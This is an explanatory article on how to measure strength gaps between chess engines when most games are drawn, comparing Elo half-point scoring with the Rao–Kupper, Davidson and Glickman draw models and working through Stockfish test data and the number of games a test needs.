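# Measuring capability gaps between superhuman systems when most contests end in ties

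## What does a rating difference mean when most games are drawn?

The strongest chess-playing programs, called engines, are far better than any human player, and when two of them meet from an ordinary starting position, nearly every game ends in a draw. This makes their strength hard to compare. Strength is usually measured by a rating, a number calculated from game results, but a long run of draws can mean either that the engines are equally strong or that chess gives the stronger one too few chances to win. Engine developers have faced this problem longer than anyone else, and have played millions of test games to deal with it. The same problem now arises when two AI models answer nearly every question in an exam correctly.

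### The Elo formula

The main rating system in chess takes its name from Arpad Elo, who devised it in the late 1950s. The US Chess Federation adopted it in the early 1960s and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. It works with a player's score, which is wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

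Someone who already has the score s from a match can run the formula backwards. The result is the Elo gap:

Elo gap = 400 × log10( s / (1 − s) )

| Score | Elo gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 90.9% | 400 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Near a score of 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, rising to about 20 near 90%. If a player wins every game, the gap is very large but cannot be measured from the score.

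In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million human tournament games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900. The formula did reasonably well, but White, who moves first, scored better than it predicts, with an advantage equivalent to 35 rating points among humans and 39 among engines. Against much stronger opponents, humans also did better than predicted, while engines did worse.

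Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, point out that the zero point and the scale are arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, and FIFA, which rates national football teams by the same method, divides the rating difference by 600, while FIDE divides it by 400. A single rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents, and only after somebody has fixed one player's rating as an anchor.

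The developers of Stockfish, an engine that regularly wins the engine championships, warn against comparing ratings from groups with different anchors. Some lists rate Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was at 2,872 when Berg wrote. Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap because they come from different pools. Connecting the pools would require a human who could play Stockfish enough to get at least a few draws and wins.

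### A draw as half a win

Elo's formula predicts a score in which a draw counts as half a win, so the same score can come from different numbers of draws. Sixty wins and forty losses make 60%, as do twenty wins and eighty draws, so both records yield the same Elo gap.

There is a reasonable case for counting a draw as half a win. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) treats two draws between the same two players as equivalent to one win and one loss. Two wins, one loss and two draws should then lead to the same verdict on relative strength as three wins and two losses, since both score three points out of five, even though the players in the first match were more prone to draw.

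The convention doesn't specify how often draws should happen. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked backwards from Elo's procedure to find a model of draws that fits it. In their model, a player with expected score p wins with probability p², loses with probability (1 − p)², and draws with probability 2p(1 − p). Each game is like two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, where two heads are a win, two tails are a loss, and one of each is a draw. The expected score is still p. For equal players, p is one half, so under this model they draw exactly half their games.

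That draw rate is roughly right for strong human players. Berg found that equally matched players rated 2,500 and above draw around 50% of their games. Top engines draw at a very different rate, and the Elo formula has no setting to adjust for this.

### Nineteen wins, two losses and seventy-nine draws

An engine's results depend heavily on match conditions, so testers fix those conditions in advance. One is the time control, the thinking time each side gets. Stockfish's developers run many of their tests at 60+0.6, which means 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. Engines also tend to repeat the same games, so testers start them from an opening book, a set of positions a few moves into the game. TCEC, an engine championship, picks positions at random from a book of 1,000 for one of its leagues.

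Any such position may favour one colour, so the engines play it twice, swapping colours, and the testers score the two games together as a game pair. A pair has five possible scores, from two losses to two wins, and two draws score the same as one win each. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, which describes the methods of the project's testing platform, scoring games in pairs requires substantially less testing than scoring them singly.

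In an example from the Stockfish project, one engine wins 19 games of a 100-game match, loses 2 and draws 79. Its score is (19 + 39.5) / 100, or 58.5%, and the Elo gap is 400 × log10(0.585/0.415), or about 60. The project calls this a convincing win with a small Elo difference. Under Elo's implicit model, the same score would come from a much closer match, with roughly 34 wins, 17 losses and 49 draws.

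The next table keeps the 19 wins and 2 losses and changes only the number of draws around them.

| Draws | Games | Score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 90.5% | 391 |
| 21 | 42 | 70.2% | 149 |
| 79 | 100 | 58.5% | 60 |
| 979 | 1,000 | 50.9% | 6 |

Draws also limit the rating gap a match can show. If a fraction d of the games is drawn, even an engine that wins all the others cannot show a gap above 400 × log10((2 − d)/d). At 79% draws the limit is 74 points, and the winner's lead in Stockfish's example was already most of that.

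Which engine is stronger, by how much, and on what scale are separate questions, and we can answer them from this match with very different degrees of confidence. There is little doubt about which engine is stronger, because one engine won 19 of the 21 decisive games (those not drawn). If each of those games had been a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 4,500 matches.

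The 60 Elo difference is a good measure of the score to expect in another match under the same conditions. But the win–loss ratio, one side's wins divided by its losses, is 9.5, which a reader can't work out from the Elo difference alone. Both figures are valid, but draws pull the Elo difference towards zero and don't affect the win–loss ratio. The announcement of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gives both kinds of figure, reporting that the new version gains up to 44 Elo on Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses.

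Even for a given pair of engines, the Elo gap depends on the openings used. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports two matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, both played at a time control of 60+0.6. The gap was 72 Elo with a book of ordinary three-move openings and 164 Elo with a book of unbalanced openings, which give one colour a clear advantage.

### Stronger players draw more

Draws become more common as players improve. If they were equally common at every level, a rating list could account for them with a single adjustment. Berg found that draw rates rose with rating, from 35% to 55% between equally rated humans and from 46% to 84% between equally rated engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, found the same trend in 149,731 games of correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and the top players draw about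 95% of the time.

Those comparisons use different players at each level, who might differ in style as well as strength. A cleaner test keeps the same player and changes its thinking time. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero play itself at ordinary chess and at nine variants with slightly altered rules. It played 10,000 games of each at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. In every variant, the longer thinking time produced a larger share of draws.

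Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 played 35,840 game pairs from three-move openings at a time control of 10+0.1, and another 35,840 at 60+0.6.

| Time control | Pairs Stockfish 17 won | Tied pairs | Pairs Stockfish 17 lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | 19,151 | 16,073 (45%) | 616 | 108 |
| 60+0.6 | 13,475 | 22,234 (62%) | 131 | 72 |

With more time, the older engine won far fewer pairs. Stockfish 17 won 31 pairs for every one it lost at the fast time control and 103 at the slow one. But the Elo gap shrank by a third, because so many wins became ties. Someone looking only at the rating would conclude that the two engines get closer in strength when they think longer, while someone looking at the ratio of pairs would conclude the opposite.

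### A 98.7% draw rate at evaluation zero

Stockfish gives each position an evaluation, in units originally based on the value of a pawn. An evaluation of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means that both sides are equally likely to win. The developers use a win–draw–loss model to turn evaluations into probabilities, and they refit it from time to time as the engine changes. Next Chess Move, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish, lists the refit of 1 September 2026 in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The refit used 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games between versions of Stockfish and gave a draw rate of 98.7% at an evaluation of zero.

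The model is a pair of S-shaped curves, one for wins and one for losses. At an evaluation of x, the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp((1 − x)/w)), where w is the width of the curve, about 0.2 in the September fit. The chance of losing follows the same formula with −x in place of x, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. At x = 0, a win and a loss each have a probability of about 0.66%, so the chance of a draw is 98.7%. Even at +0.5, the better side wins only about 7.5% of the time, and about 92% of games end in a draw.

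The 98.7% comes from the model's estimate of how often positions with a given evaluation and a given amount of material led to a win, a draw or a loss. It is not the share of its games that Stockfish draws. It applies when the pieces left on the board total 58 points out of a possible 78, on the traditional count that gives a pawn 1 and a queen 9. The games were between versions of Stockfish of almost identical strength. An earlier revision, in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, had restricted the data to games at 60+0.6 with each engine running on a single processor thread.

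Most of those limits matter little compared with the choice of openings. The games began from unbalanced positions, and only about half of the 109 million positions came from games that ended in a draw. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) lists a July 2026 Stockfish test with 98,697 draws in 205,800 games, or 48%. So the same engine can have a draw rate near 99% from level positions in the middle of a game and below 50% over whole games. Neither figure measures how often Stockfish would draw against a different engine, or with hours of thinking time.

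The model's draw rate also doesn't track the engine's progress very well. Its developers expect the draw rate at an evaluation of zero to slowly approach 100% as engines get stronger. But the March 2025 fit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), gave 99.0%, slightly more than the newer fit, although the engine improved in between. The way Stockfish evaluates positions probably changed too, and with it the set of positions it evaluates as zero.

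### Equal players, or a test that cannot separate them

Elo counts a draw as evidence that the two players are equal. A match of only draws gives a rating gap of zero, and a draw between players with the same rating changes neither rating.

Tic-tac-toe shows the problem with taking that literally. *Game Theory* (2015), a textbook, lists tic-tac-toe and draughts among the games in which either player can force a draw. Two people who have learned how to do this in tic-tac-toe will draw every game they play against each other. Even if one has memorised the right replies and the other can work out the best move in any game, their tic-tac-toe results will not show the difference.

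Whether chess belongs in the same class was an open question when the textbook appeared, but Tomašev and colleagues call it widely hypothesised that perfect play leads to a draw. Their own results suggest this too, since draws became more common and White's score in ordinary chess fell from 51.8% to 50.8% as AlphaZero's thinking time rose from a second to a minute a move. If the hypothesis is right, a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake large enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one. An engine that makes slightly smaller or rarer mistakes will often get the better position and still only draw. On Stockfish's own curves, for example, more than nine games in ten are drawn when one side has a half-pawn advantage.

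We can choose between the two readings for Stockfish 17 and 14. The engines tied 62% of their game pairs from ordinary openings at 60+0.6. From unbalanced openings, they tied 15%, and Stockfish 17 won 30,376 of the 35,840 pairs and lost 195. If the ties had reflected equal strength, changing the starting positions could hardly have turned most of them into wins for the same engine.

In other cases, a rating gap near zero does mean the systems are about equally strong. The July 2026 test compared Stockfish with a slightly modified copy of itself. More than half the games were decisive, and the modified copy won 53,879 and lost 53,224, a gap of about one Elo point. An almost even split across so many decisive games is much better evidence of near-equality than a match with hardly any wins, even though both would produce a gap close to zero.

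Go games are rarely drawn. Black moves first, and White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point rules out a tie on points, so almost every game has a winner and a match score can reach 100%. An engine that is 9.5 times as likely to win as to lose would show a gap of 391 Elo at Go, compared with 60 for the same ratio in Stockfish's example. But this test could also fail to separate two sufficiently strong players. With perfect play, a given komi must favour either Black or White, so two perfect players would each win one game in every game pair, always with the favoured colour.

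## Which statistical models treat a draw as more than half a win?

Elo's formula predicts only a player's expected score, not how that score splits into wins, draws and losses. Since the 1960s, statisticians have written models that give each of the three results its own probability, and researchers now fit the same statistical models to people's votes between AI models. Each has a parameter for how readily players draw and implies a weight for a draw, meaning the wins and losses that would shift the ratings by the same amount. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a draw counts as a win plus a loss. In Davidson's 1970 model, it counts as half a win plus half a loss, as in a tournament table.

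When nearly every game ends in a draw, the choice of model greatly changes the estimated gap. If an engine wins 53 games of a 1,000-game match, draws 942 and loses 5, its lead is 17 Elo points when each draw counts as half a win, 209 under Rao and Kupper's model and 410 under Davidson's.

### Bradley–Terry with draws split in half

All these models build on one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparisons that always produce a winner. Every player i has a positive strength π_i, and

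P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so doubling both changes nothing. A rating is 400 × log10 π plus an arbitrary constant, and writing this expression in terms of ratings gives Elo's formula.

Statisticians usually estimate players' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If one player wins each game with probability p, a match with w wins and l losses has a probability proportional to p^w × (1 − p)^l, which peaks at p = w / (w + l). This expression has no term for draws, so statisticians usually count each draw as half a win and half a loss. This replaces w and l with the two players' scores, and the strength ratio is then the ratio of the scores. In the example, scores of 524 and 476 give a ratio of 1.10 and a gap of 17 Elo points.

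Elo's own procedure adjusts ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The constant K sets the size of the step. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that, when there are only wins and losses, these steps lead towards the maximum-likelihood ratings. The procedure can still be run with draws, each scored as one half. They found that it fits a coin-toss model of draws. For a score of 52.4%, that model gives roughly 275 wins, 500 draws and 225 losses per thousand games, which matches the score but not the actual split of results.

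### Rao–Kupper: a draw is a difference below a threshold

In Rao and Kupper's model, each player's performance varies from game to game around the player's rating. The player who performs better wins only if the margin exceeds a threshold of η rating points. Otherwise the game is a draw.

If the difference in performance follows the S-shaped curve behind Elo's formula, a player with a rating lead of v wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((η − v)/400)). Writing θ for 10^(η/400) and going back to strengths gives the formulas as Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, sets them out:

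P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

P(j wins) = π_j / (θπ_i + π_j)

P(draw) = (θ² − 1) × P(i wins) × P(j wins)

The last line is 1 minus the other two. At θ = 1 there is no threshold and there are no draws. Equal players draw (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) of their games. The same θ applies to every pair, so in this model two beginners with equal ratings draw as often as two champions with equal ratings.

A draw's weight comes from the product in the last line. Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the games, so a draw contributes one factor for a win and one for a loss, just as two decisive games would if each player won one. Each player therefore gets credit for a whole win, twice the half point that the tournament table gives for a draw.

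This model is the basis of BayesElo, a program by Rémi Coulom that calculates ratings from files of engine games. Coulom explains in *Bayesian Elo Rating* that the program needs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss to work out how probable the observed results are under each possible set of ratings. The program's parameter eloDraw is the threshold η in rating points, and a second parameter, eloAdvantage, is the value of moving first, about 33 points. Coulom chose the defaults that best fitted 29,610 games from WBEC, a series of engine tournaments.

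The default eloDraw of 97.3 corresponds to θ = 1.75 and implies a 27% draw rate between equal players. That was reasonable for the WBEC field, where four engines that Coulom lists drew 13% to 19% of their games, but it is far too low for the match with 942 draws.

The match's own win and loss rates determine both θ and the strength ratio. A win rate of 5.3% requires θπ_j/π_i to be 0.947/0.053, or 17.9. A loss rate of 0.5% requires θπ_i/π_j to be 0.995/0.005, or 199. Multiplying the two gives θ² = 3,556, so θ is about 60 and the threshold is 710 rating points. Dividing the second by the first gives a squared strength ratio of 11.1, so the strength ratio is 3.34 and the gap is 209 rating points.

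The Rao–Kupper gap of 209 is the midpoint of two other Elo gaps. If every draw counted as a win for the leading engine, its score would be 99.5% and the gap +920. If every draw counted as a loss, its score would be 5.3% and the gap −501. The threshold is half the distance between these two gaps.

With eloDraw left at its default, the same 1,000 games give a gap of only 12 points. This calculation ignores the first-move advantage and BayesElo's prior, which assumes that ratings are close together. The default implies that equal players draw 27% of the time, which makes 942 draws overwhelming evidence that neither side is much stronger. If equal players were instead assumed to draw 97% of the time, the draws would be weak evidence about the gap, and the estimate would depend mainly on the 53 wins and 5 losses. BayesElo can refit eloDraw and the first-move advantage to the games it is rating,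 but only if the user asks it to.

### Davidson: the win–loss ratio survives

Davidson didn't begin with a picture of play. He required that the chances of winning and losing stay in the ratio of the strengths, as they do without draws, and that the chance of a draw be proportional to the geometric mean of those two chances (the square root of their product). With ν as the constant of proportionality, and the three probabilities adding up to 1, the model is

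P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(j wins) = π_j / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(draw) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

Equal players draw a share ν/(2 + ν) of their games, so ν = 0 means they never draw and ν = 2 means they draw half their games. As with θ, the same value of ν applies to all pairs at all levels. Because of the square root, a draw counts as half a win and half a loss.

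That is the tournament weight, yet the model's gap is 24 times the one from half-points. The reason is that ν is free to absorb the draws. A match between two players has two independent results, the share of wins and the share of losses, and the model has two quantities to adjust, the strength ratio and ν. The best fit therefore reproduces the match exactly, which makes the strength ratio equal to wins divided by losses:

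π_i / π_j = 53 / 5 = 10.6

On the rating scale that is 410 points. The draws determine only ν, which is 942 / √(53 × 5), or about 58.

Engine testers arrived at the same measure without the model. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a drawn game as unfinished and playing another until one engine wins. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on the engine Komodo, replied that ratings of this kind were already called WILO, for wins and losses. Their advantage, he wrote, is that gains in strength don't shrink when the engines get more time, and may even grow.

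Results between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 are consistent with his view. The WILO formula, applied to the game pairs each version won from ordinary openings, gives a gap of 597 points at a time control of 10+0.1 and 805 at 60+0.6, while the Elo gap shrinks by a third.

As a shortcut, Kaufman also suggested playing from openings near the line between a win and a draw, calculating ratings normally, and doubling the gain. The factor of two has some basis in Davidson's model. Edwards shows that setting ν to 2 turns the chance of winning into (√π_i / (√π_i + √π_j))². This is the coin-toss model behind Elo's half-points, with the square roots of Davidson's strengths in place of Elo's. Taking a square root halves a logarithm, so the Davidson gap is exactly twice the Elo gap. Openings near the win–draw line produce about as many draws as ν = 2 implies, but the shortcut is only approximate because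 the colour with the better position wins many of those games whichever engine has it.

In a pool of three or more engines, draws again affect the gaps Davidson's model estimates. In that model, equal players draw most often, so a pair that draws more than other pairs is probably closer in strength. WILO discards this information. Ed Schröder, who runs an engine rating list, recalculated it without draws and posted the result in Blass's discussion. Stockfish 13 came first with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, 449 points ahead of Stockfish 11, but the calculation didn't include how often either engine had drawn, or with whom.

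### Should draws shrink the gap?

The statistician H. A. David objected to Davidson's model because draws between two players who play only each other don't change the estimated gap between them. Edwards agrees. If one player beats another 48–24 with no draws, the model gives a strength ratio of 2. If the same score comes from 32 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, the ratio is 4. Edwards thinks many draws should instead make us see the players as closer in strength.

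His alternative keeps Davidson's rule for the number of draws but makes the strength ratio equal to the ratio of expected scores. The ratio is then 2 in both matches, and for two players the gap is the ordinary Elo gap. In an all-play-all tournament with more players, however, the alternative model can rank a player above someone who scored more points. Edwards avoids this by estimating the strengths first and the draw parameter afterwards. Davidson proved that his own model never reverses the points order, and pointed out that Rao and Kupper's sometimes does.

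The argument for Davidson's ratio is that it isolates decisive games. Glickman (2025) keeps it in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* because adding a third possible result should not distort the comparison of wins with losses. This seems the better argument for engines. Edwards's intuition works if a draw is a sign of equality, but draws between very strong engines often aren't.

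### One match on three scales

The next table keeps the 53 wins and 5 losses and varies the draws, refitting θ and ν each time.

| Draws | Half-points | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410 | 410 | 410 |
| 58 | 153 | 254 | 410 |
| 942 | 17 | 209 | 410 |
| 9,942 | 2 | 205 | 410 |

Without draws the models are identical. As draws take over, the Rao–Kupper gap levels off at half the Davidson gap.

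A rating point means something different in each column, so the three figures for 942 draws estimate different quantities. A lead of 400 in half-point Elo means scoring ten points for every point the opponent scores. On Davidson's scale, it means ten wins for every loss, however many games are drawn. On the Rao–Kupper scale, it is a distance between two performance curves, and its effect on results depends on the width of the threshold. All three models predict the same score, 524 points, in another 1,000 games under the same conditions.

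We also cannot tell from the match which model is right. Rao–Kupper and Davidson both reproduce its wins, draws and losses exactly, and both predict that equal engines would draw about 97% of their games under these conditions.

Adding a third engine would let us test the scales against each other. Suppose that A beats B with 53 wins, 942 draws and 5 losses, B beats C by the same margin, and the draw parameters stay fixed. Adding the two gaps predicts that A will score 54.8% against C with half-points, 57.7% with Davidson's model, and 57.8% with Rao and Kupper's. A few thousand games between A and C could separate half-points from the other two, but no practical match would separate Davidson from Rao–Kupper here, even though one model's gap is twice the other's.

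Removing draws from the estimate makes it depend almost entirely on a handful of losses. If one of the five losses had been a draw, the Davidson gap would be 449 instead of 410 and the Rao–Kupper gap 229 instead of 209, while the half-point gap would still be 17. With no losses, the Davidson and Rao–Kupper gaps would both be infinite. BayesElo's prior keeps such gaps finite. In Coulom's example, a single win puts the winner 82 points ahead, and ten wins out of ten put it 338 ahead.

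### Which weight fits engine games?

The models make different predictions when opponents vary widely in strength. As one side's chance of winning shrinks, the chance of a draw falls in proportion to it in Rao and Kupper's formula, but only in proportion to its square root in Davidson's. Laskos tested this in *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws* with five series of 1,000-game matches. In each series, he played one engine at a fixed search depth (the number of half-moves it looks ahead) against another at many different depths.

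In one experiment, Houdini at depth 5 played Stockfish at different depths. Against Stockfish at depth 6, Houdini won 241 games, drew 380 and lost 379. Against Stockfish at depth 8, it won 41, drew 235 and lost 724. Calibrating each formula on the closer depth-6 match and applying it to the wins and losses at depth 8 gives about 123 draws for Rao–Kupper and 217 for Davidson, which is much nearer the actual 235.

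Laskos fitted a formula with an adjustable exponent, equal to 1 for Rao–Kupper and 2 for Davidson. The five series gave exponents of 1.96, 1.64, 1.94, 2.48 and 2.17, an average of 2.04. He concluded that BayesElo was the wrong program for rating engines.

Daniel Shawul, another engine developer, agreed about the two models but had a low opinion of the method. He objected that the exponent varied too much and that a model should be tested on games that weren't used to fit it. He and Coulom had done this in an unpublished study, using the large game collections of CCRL and CEGT, two groups that publish engine rating lists. They divided the games into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. According to Shawul, Davidson's model did clearly better than Rao–Kupper but not much better than a third model, Glenn–David.

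Glenn–David also has a threshold, but performance follows the bell-shaped normal curve instead of the logistic one. A draw counts for more than half a win but less than a whole one, and about one and a half draws equal a win plus a loss. Laskos considered the normal curve plausible because a game adds up many small errors, and such sums tend towards that curve. H. G. Muller, a developer who took part in the same discussion, doubted this because one bad move can decide a game of chess. He argued that if the threshold model gave the wrong number of draws, the logistic curve itself was probably wrong, which would be a bigger problem than the weight of a draw.

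In another discussion, *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)*, Kaufman put the burden of proof on critics of Davidson's model because its weights match the way tournaments score draws. Muller answered that the scoring rules are irrelevant and that calculations should be judged by how few games they need to get close to the true strengths. He thought the data showed that a draw is stronger evidence of equality than an equal number of wins and losses.

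For engines, the evidence favours Davidson over Rao–Kupper, but it comes from games with far fewer draws than today's top engines produce. No match in Laskos's series had more than 41% draws. At 94% draws, the two models make such similar predictions that Davidson's better fit at lower draw rates hardly settles which model's estimate of the gap to quote.

All three models have the weakness of using a single draw parameter for every player. Joe (1990), in *Extended Use of Paired Comparison Models, with Application to Chess Rankings*, ranked 64 top players since 1800 and found that Davidson's model fitted poorly because some players draw much more than others. Shawul cited this against Davidson's model, but Coulom pointed out that Joe had not compared that model with the alternatives, which would fit equally poorly.

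### Glickman: draws rise with the average strength

A model can instead tie the number of draws to the players' level. Glickman's does so by adding one term to Davidson's. Let λ_i be the natural logarithm of π_i, and let m be the average of λ_i and λ_j. Leaving colour aside for a moment,

P(i wins) = exp(λ_i) / D

P(j wins) = exp(λ_j) / D

P(draw) = exp(β0 + (1 + β1)m) / D

where D is the sum of the three numerators. If β1 is zero, this is Davidson's model with ν = exp(β0). If β1 is positive, stronger pairs draw more often at the same rating difference. The ratio of wins to losses is still the ratio of the strengths.

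Two more parameters, α0 and α1, account for colour. The formulas for a win and a loss add (α0 + α1m)/4 to White's λ and subtract it from Black's, so the advantage of moving first can also grow with the players' level.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019, where players range from novices to masters. The estimate of β1 was 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138, so draws clearly became more common as players got stronger. He compared versions of the model using the deviance information criterion, which balances fit against complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of two or three already counts as support for the lower-scoring model. The full model scored 43,821, and the version with β1 fixed at zero scored 44,553.

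The model gives a draw probability of 23.8% for two average players, rated about 1,500. For two players at λ = 2, a rating of about 1,850, the paper gives 48.9%, but its own formula and estimates give 28.4%. The published calculation uses λ = 1 in the numerator for a draw and λ = 0 in the numerators for a win and a loss. Extended to players rated 2,700, the formula gives only about 42%, while Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) puts the figure for elite grandmasters above 70%. A linear dependence on average strength may therefore underestimate draws between top players, and Glickman suggests replacing it with a flexible curve.

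### Correspondence chess

The model's largest practical trial has been in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) was using a rating system from the 1980s. As the players' engines improved, strong players found it harder to beat even somewhat weaker opponents, and the draw rate at the top reached about 95%.

Under Elo's update rule, ratings stagnate when most games are draws. A draw between equally rated players leaves their ratings unchanged. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, so they lose 0.26 × K points for a draw and have few wins with which to regain them. A player who draws 95% of games against a group of opponents and wins the rest can hold a lead of only 17 points over them.

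The ICCF commissioned a new rating system from Glickman in 2021 and adopted it in 2023. Glickman based it on the strength-dependent model, which he fitted to 149,731 correspondence games, and designed it to recalculate ratings period by period as players' strength changes. If equal players at some level draw 95% of the time, the model gives a 200-point favourite an expected score of about 51.5%, so a draw is very close to the predicted result and now lowers the favourite's rating very little.

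In this model, a draw raises the estimate of a pair's average strength, and a decisive game lowers it. Where the expected draw rate is 95%, a decisive game lowers the estimate 19 times as much as a draw raises it, so the changes balance if the players draw as often as the model predicts. If they draw more often than that, both players' estimated strengths will drift upwards.

Published evidence on the new system's performance is favourable but limited. Austin Lockwood, the ICCF's services director, told Harvard Gazette that the change had gone smoothly and "does seem to be performing well so far", citing the small number of complaints. The lack of complaints is evidence that players accept the ratings. To know whether the new ratings predict results better than the old ones, the ICCF would have to compare both systems' forecasts for the same games.

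### What can an isolated pair reveal about its own level?

The ICCF can learn about level from draws because it has thousands of players, linked by games and spread over a wide range of strength. When two engines play only each other, their match yields just two independent numbers. Estimating the strength ratio and the draw parameter takes both, which leaves no data for estimating level. In the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, multiplying both strengths by the same factor changes no probability.

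Glickman's model has the same problem. For an isolated pair, the draws determine only the sum β0 + β1m, so any average strength m will fit if β0 is adjusted to match. Using β0 and β1 from another pool would determine m, but only if draws arose in the same way there. With the US Open estimates, the 53–942–5 match would put the average rating of the two engines at about 8,000, which reflects the difference between human tournaments and engine tests more than the engines' strength.

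Giving each player a separate draw parameter doesn't help either. *A Statistical Model for Chess Tournaments with Draws* (2026) assigns every player a strength and a "solidity", and makes the chance of a draw proportional to the product of the two players' solidities. Multiplying every strength by four and every solidity by two doesn't change any of the predictions.

In the discussion that Kaufman took part in, Rein Halbersma suggested that rating differences should reflect how often one player errs relative to the other, and that the draw rate should reflect how often they err at all. Suppose that the losing engine in the example makes a fatal mistake in 5.3% of games and the winning engine in 0.5%, and that both then halve their error rates. The match becomes roughly 26.5 wins, 971 draws and 2.5 losses per thousand games. Davidson's gap stays at 410 and Rao and Kupper's barely changes,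 from 209 to 207, but the Elo gap falls from 17 to 8.

On this view, the only sign of the improvement is the rise in draws from 942 to 971, which safer openings could have produced without any improvement.

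## How many games does it take to tell which engine is stronger?

A few dozen games can be enough when one engine wins nearly all the decisive ones. Stockfish's developers sometimes need several hundred thousand games to tell whether a new version is stronger than the last. The number depends on how far apart the engines are and how much their results vary by luck. Draws affect both, so they can make a test longer or shorter.

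### The standard error of a score

Suppose an engine wins a share w of its games, draws a share d and loses a share l. Its score is s = w + d/2, and its lead over an even score is δ = s − ½, which equals (w − l)/2. The variance of one game's result, meaning its average squared distance from s, is

σ² = (1 − d)/4 − δ²

The first term comes from the decisive games, whose scores are each half a point above or below even. Draws add nothing because their score is exactly even. The second term is tiny in a close match and can usually be ignored.

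Over N independent games, the standard error of the score is σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many games. About 95% of the time, the observed score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the score the engine would get in an endless match. In the match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, σ is 0.213 and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 54.3% to 62.7%, or 30 to 90 Elo.

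A common shortcut uses s(1 − s) as the variance, which is correct only if no game is drawn. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which plays chess engines against each other for at most 30 games a pair, calculates its errors this way. For 30 games and an even score, the shortcut gives a standard error of 63 Elo. The correct figure is 45 if half the games are drawn and 14 if 95% are. Overstating the error makes a false claim of a difference less likely, but anyone who used the shortcut to plan a match with 95% draws would play 20 times as many games as needed.

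To plan a match, we choose N so that the lead we want to detect is z standard errors:

N = (zσ/δ)²

With z = 1.96, two equal engines would show a lead this large in only 5% of matches. But if the true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all matches will fall short of it by chance. Raising z to 2.80 gives the match an 80% chance of detecting the lead (80% power).

Tests with low power are easy to run by accident. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) used 2,700 games between strength-limited copies of Stockfish to test whether White wins less often after 1.d3 than after nine other first moves. According to the paper's simulations, the test had a 36% chance of detecting a deficit of four percentage points and a 24% chance of detecting one of three points. It would have needed about 10,000 games for an 80% chance of detecting the four-point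 deficit.

### Do draws make a test longer or shorter?

Ignoring the small δ² term, the number of games is

N = z²(1 − d) / (4δ²)

A fixed Elo gap means a fixed δ, so a higher draw rate reduces the number of games needed to tell which engine is stronger. This seems to contradict the experience of engine testers, who find that draws make tests longer.

They are usually thinking of something closer to a fixed win–loss ratio. If one engine wins r games for every one it loses, then δ = (1 − d)(r − 1) / (2(r + 1)), and putting this into the formula gives

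N = z²(r + 1)² / ((1 − d)(r − 1)²)

Now 1 − d is in the denominator, so more draws mean more games. The next table gives the number of games needed for 80% power in both cases.

| Draw rate | Games to detect 10 Elo | Win–loss ratio at 10 Elo | Games to detect a ratio of 2 | Elo gap at a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 1.06 | 71 | 120 |
| 50% | 4,700 | 1.12 | 140 | 58 |
| 80% | 1,900 | 1.34 | 350 | 23 |
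| 95% | 470 | 3.7 | 1,400 | 6 |

Both formulas are correct, but they apply to different pairs of engines. When 95% of games are drawn, a lead of 10 Elo has to come from the other 5%, so the stronger engine must win almost four games for each one it loses. Such a one-sided record is easy to recognise. If the ratio of wins to losses stays at 2, the test needs about 71 decisive games whatever the draw rate, and draws only make them take longer to collect.

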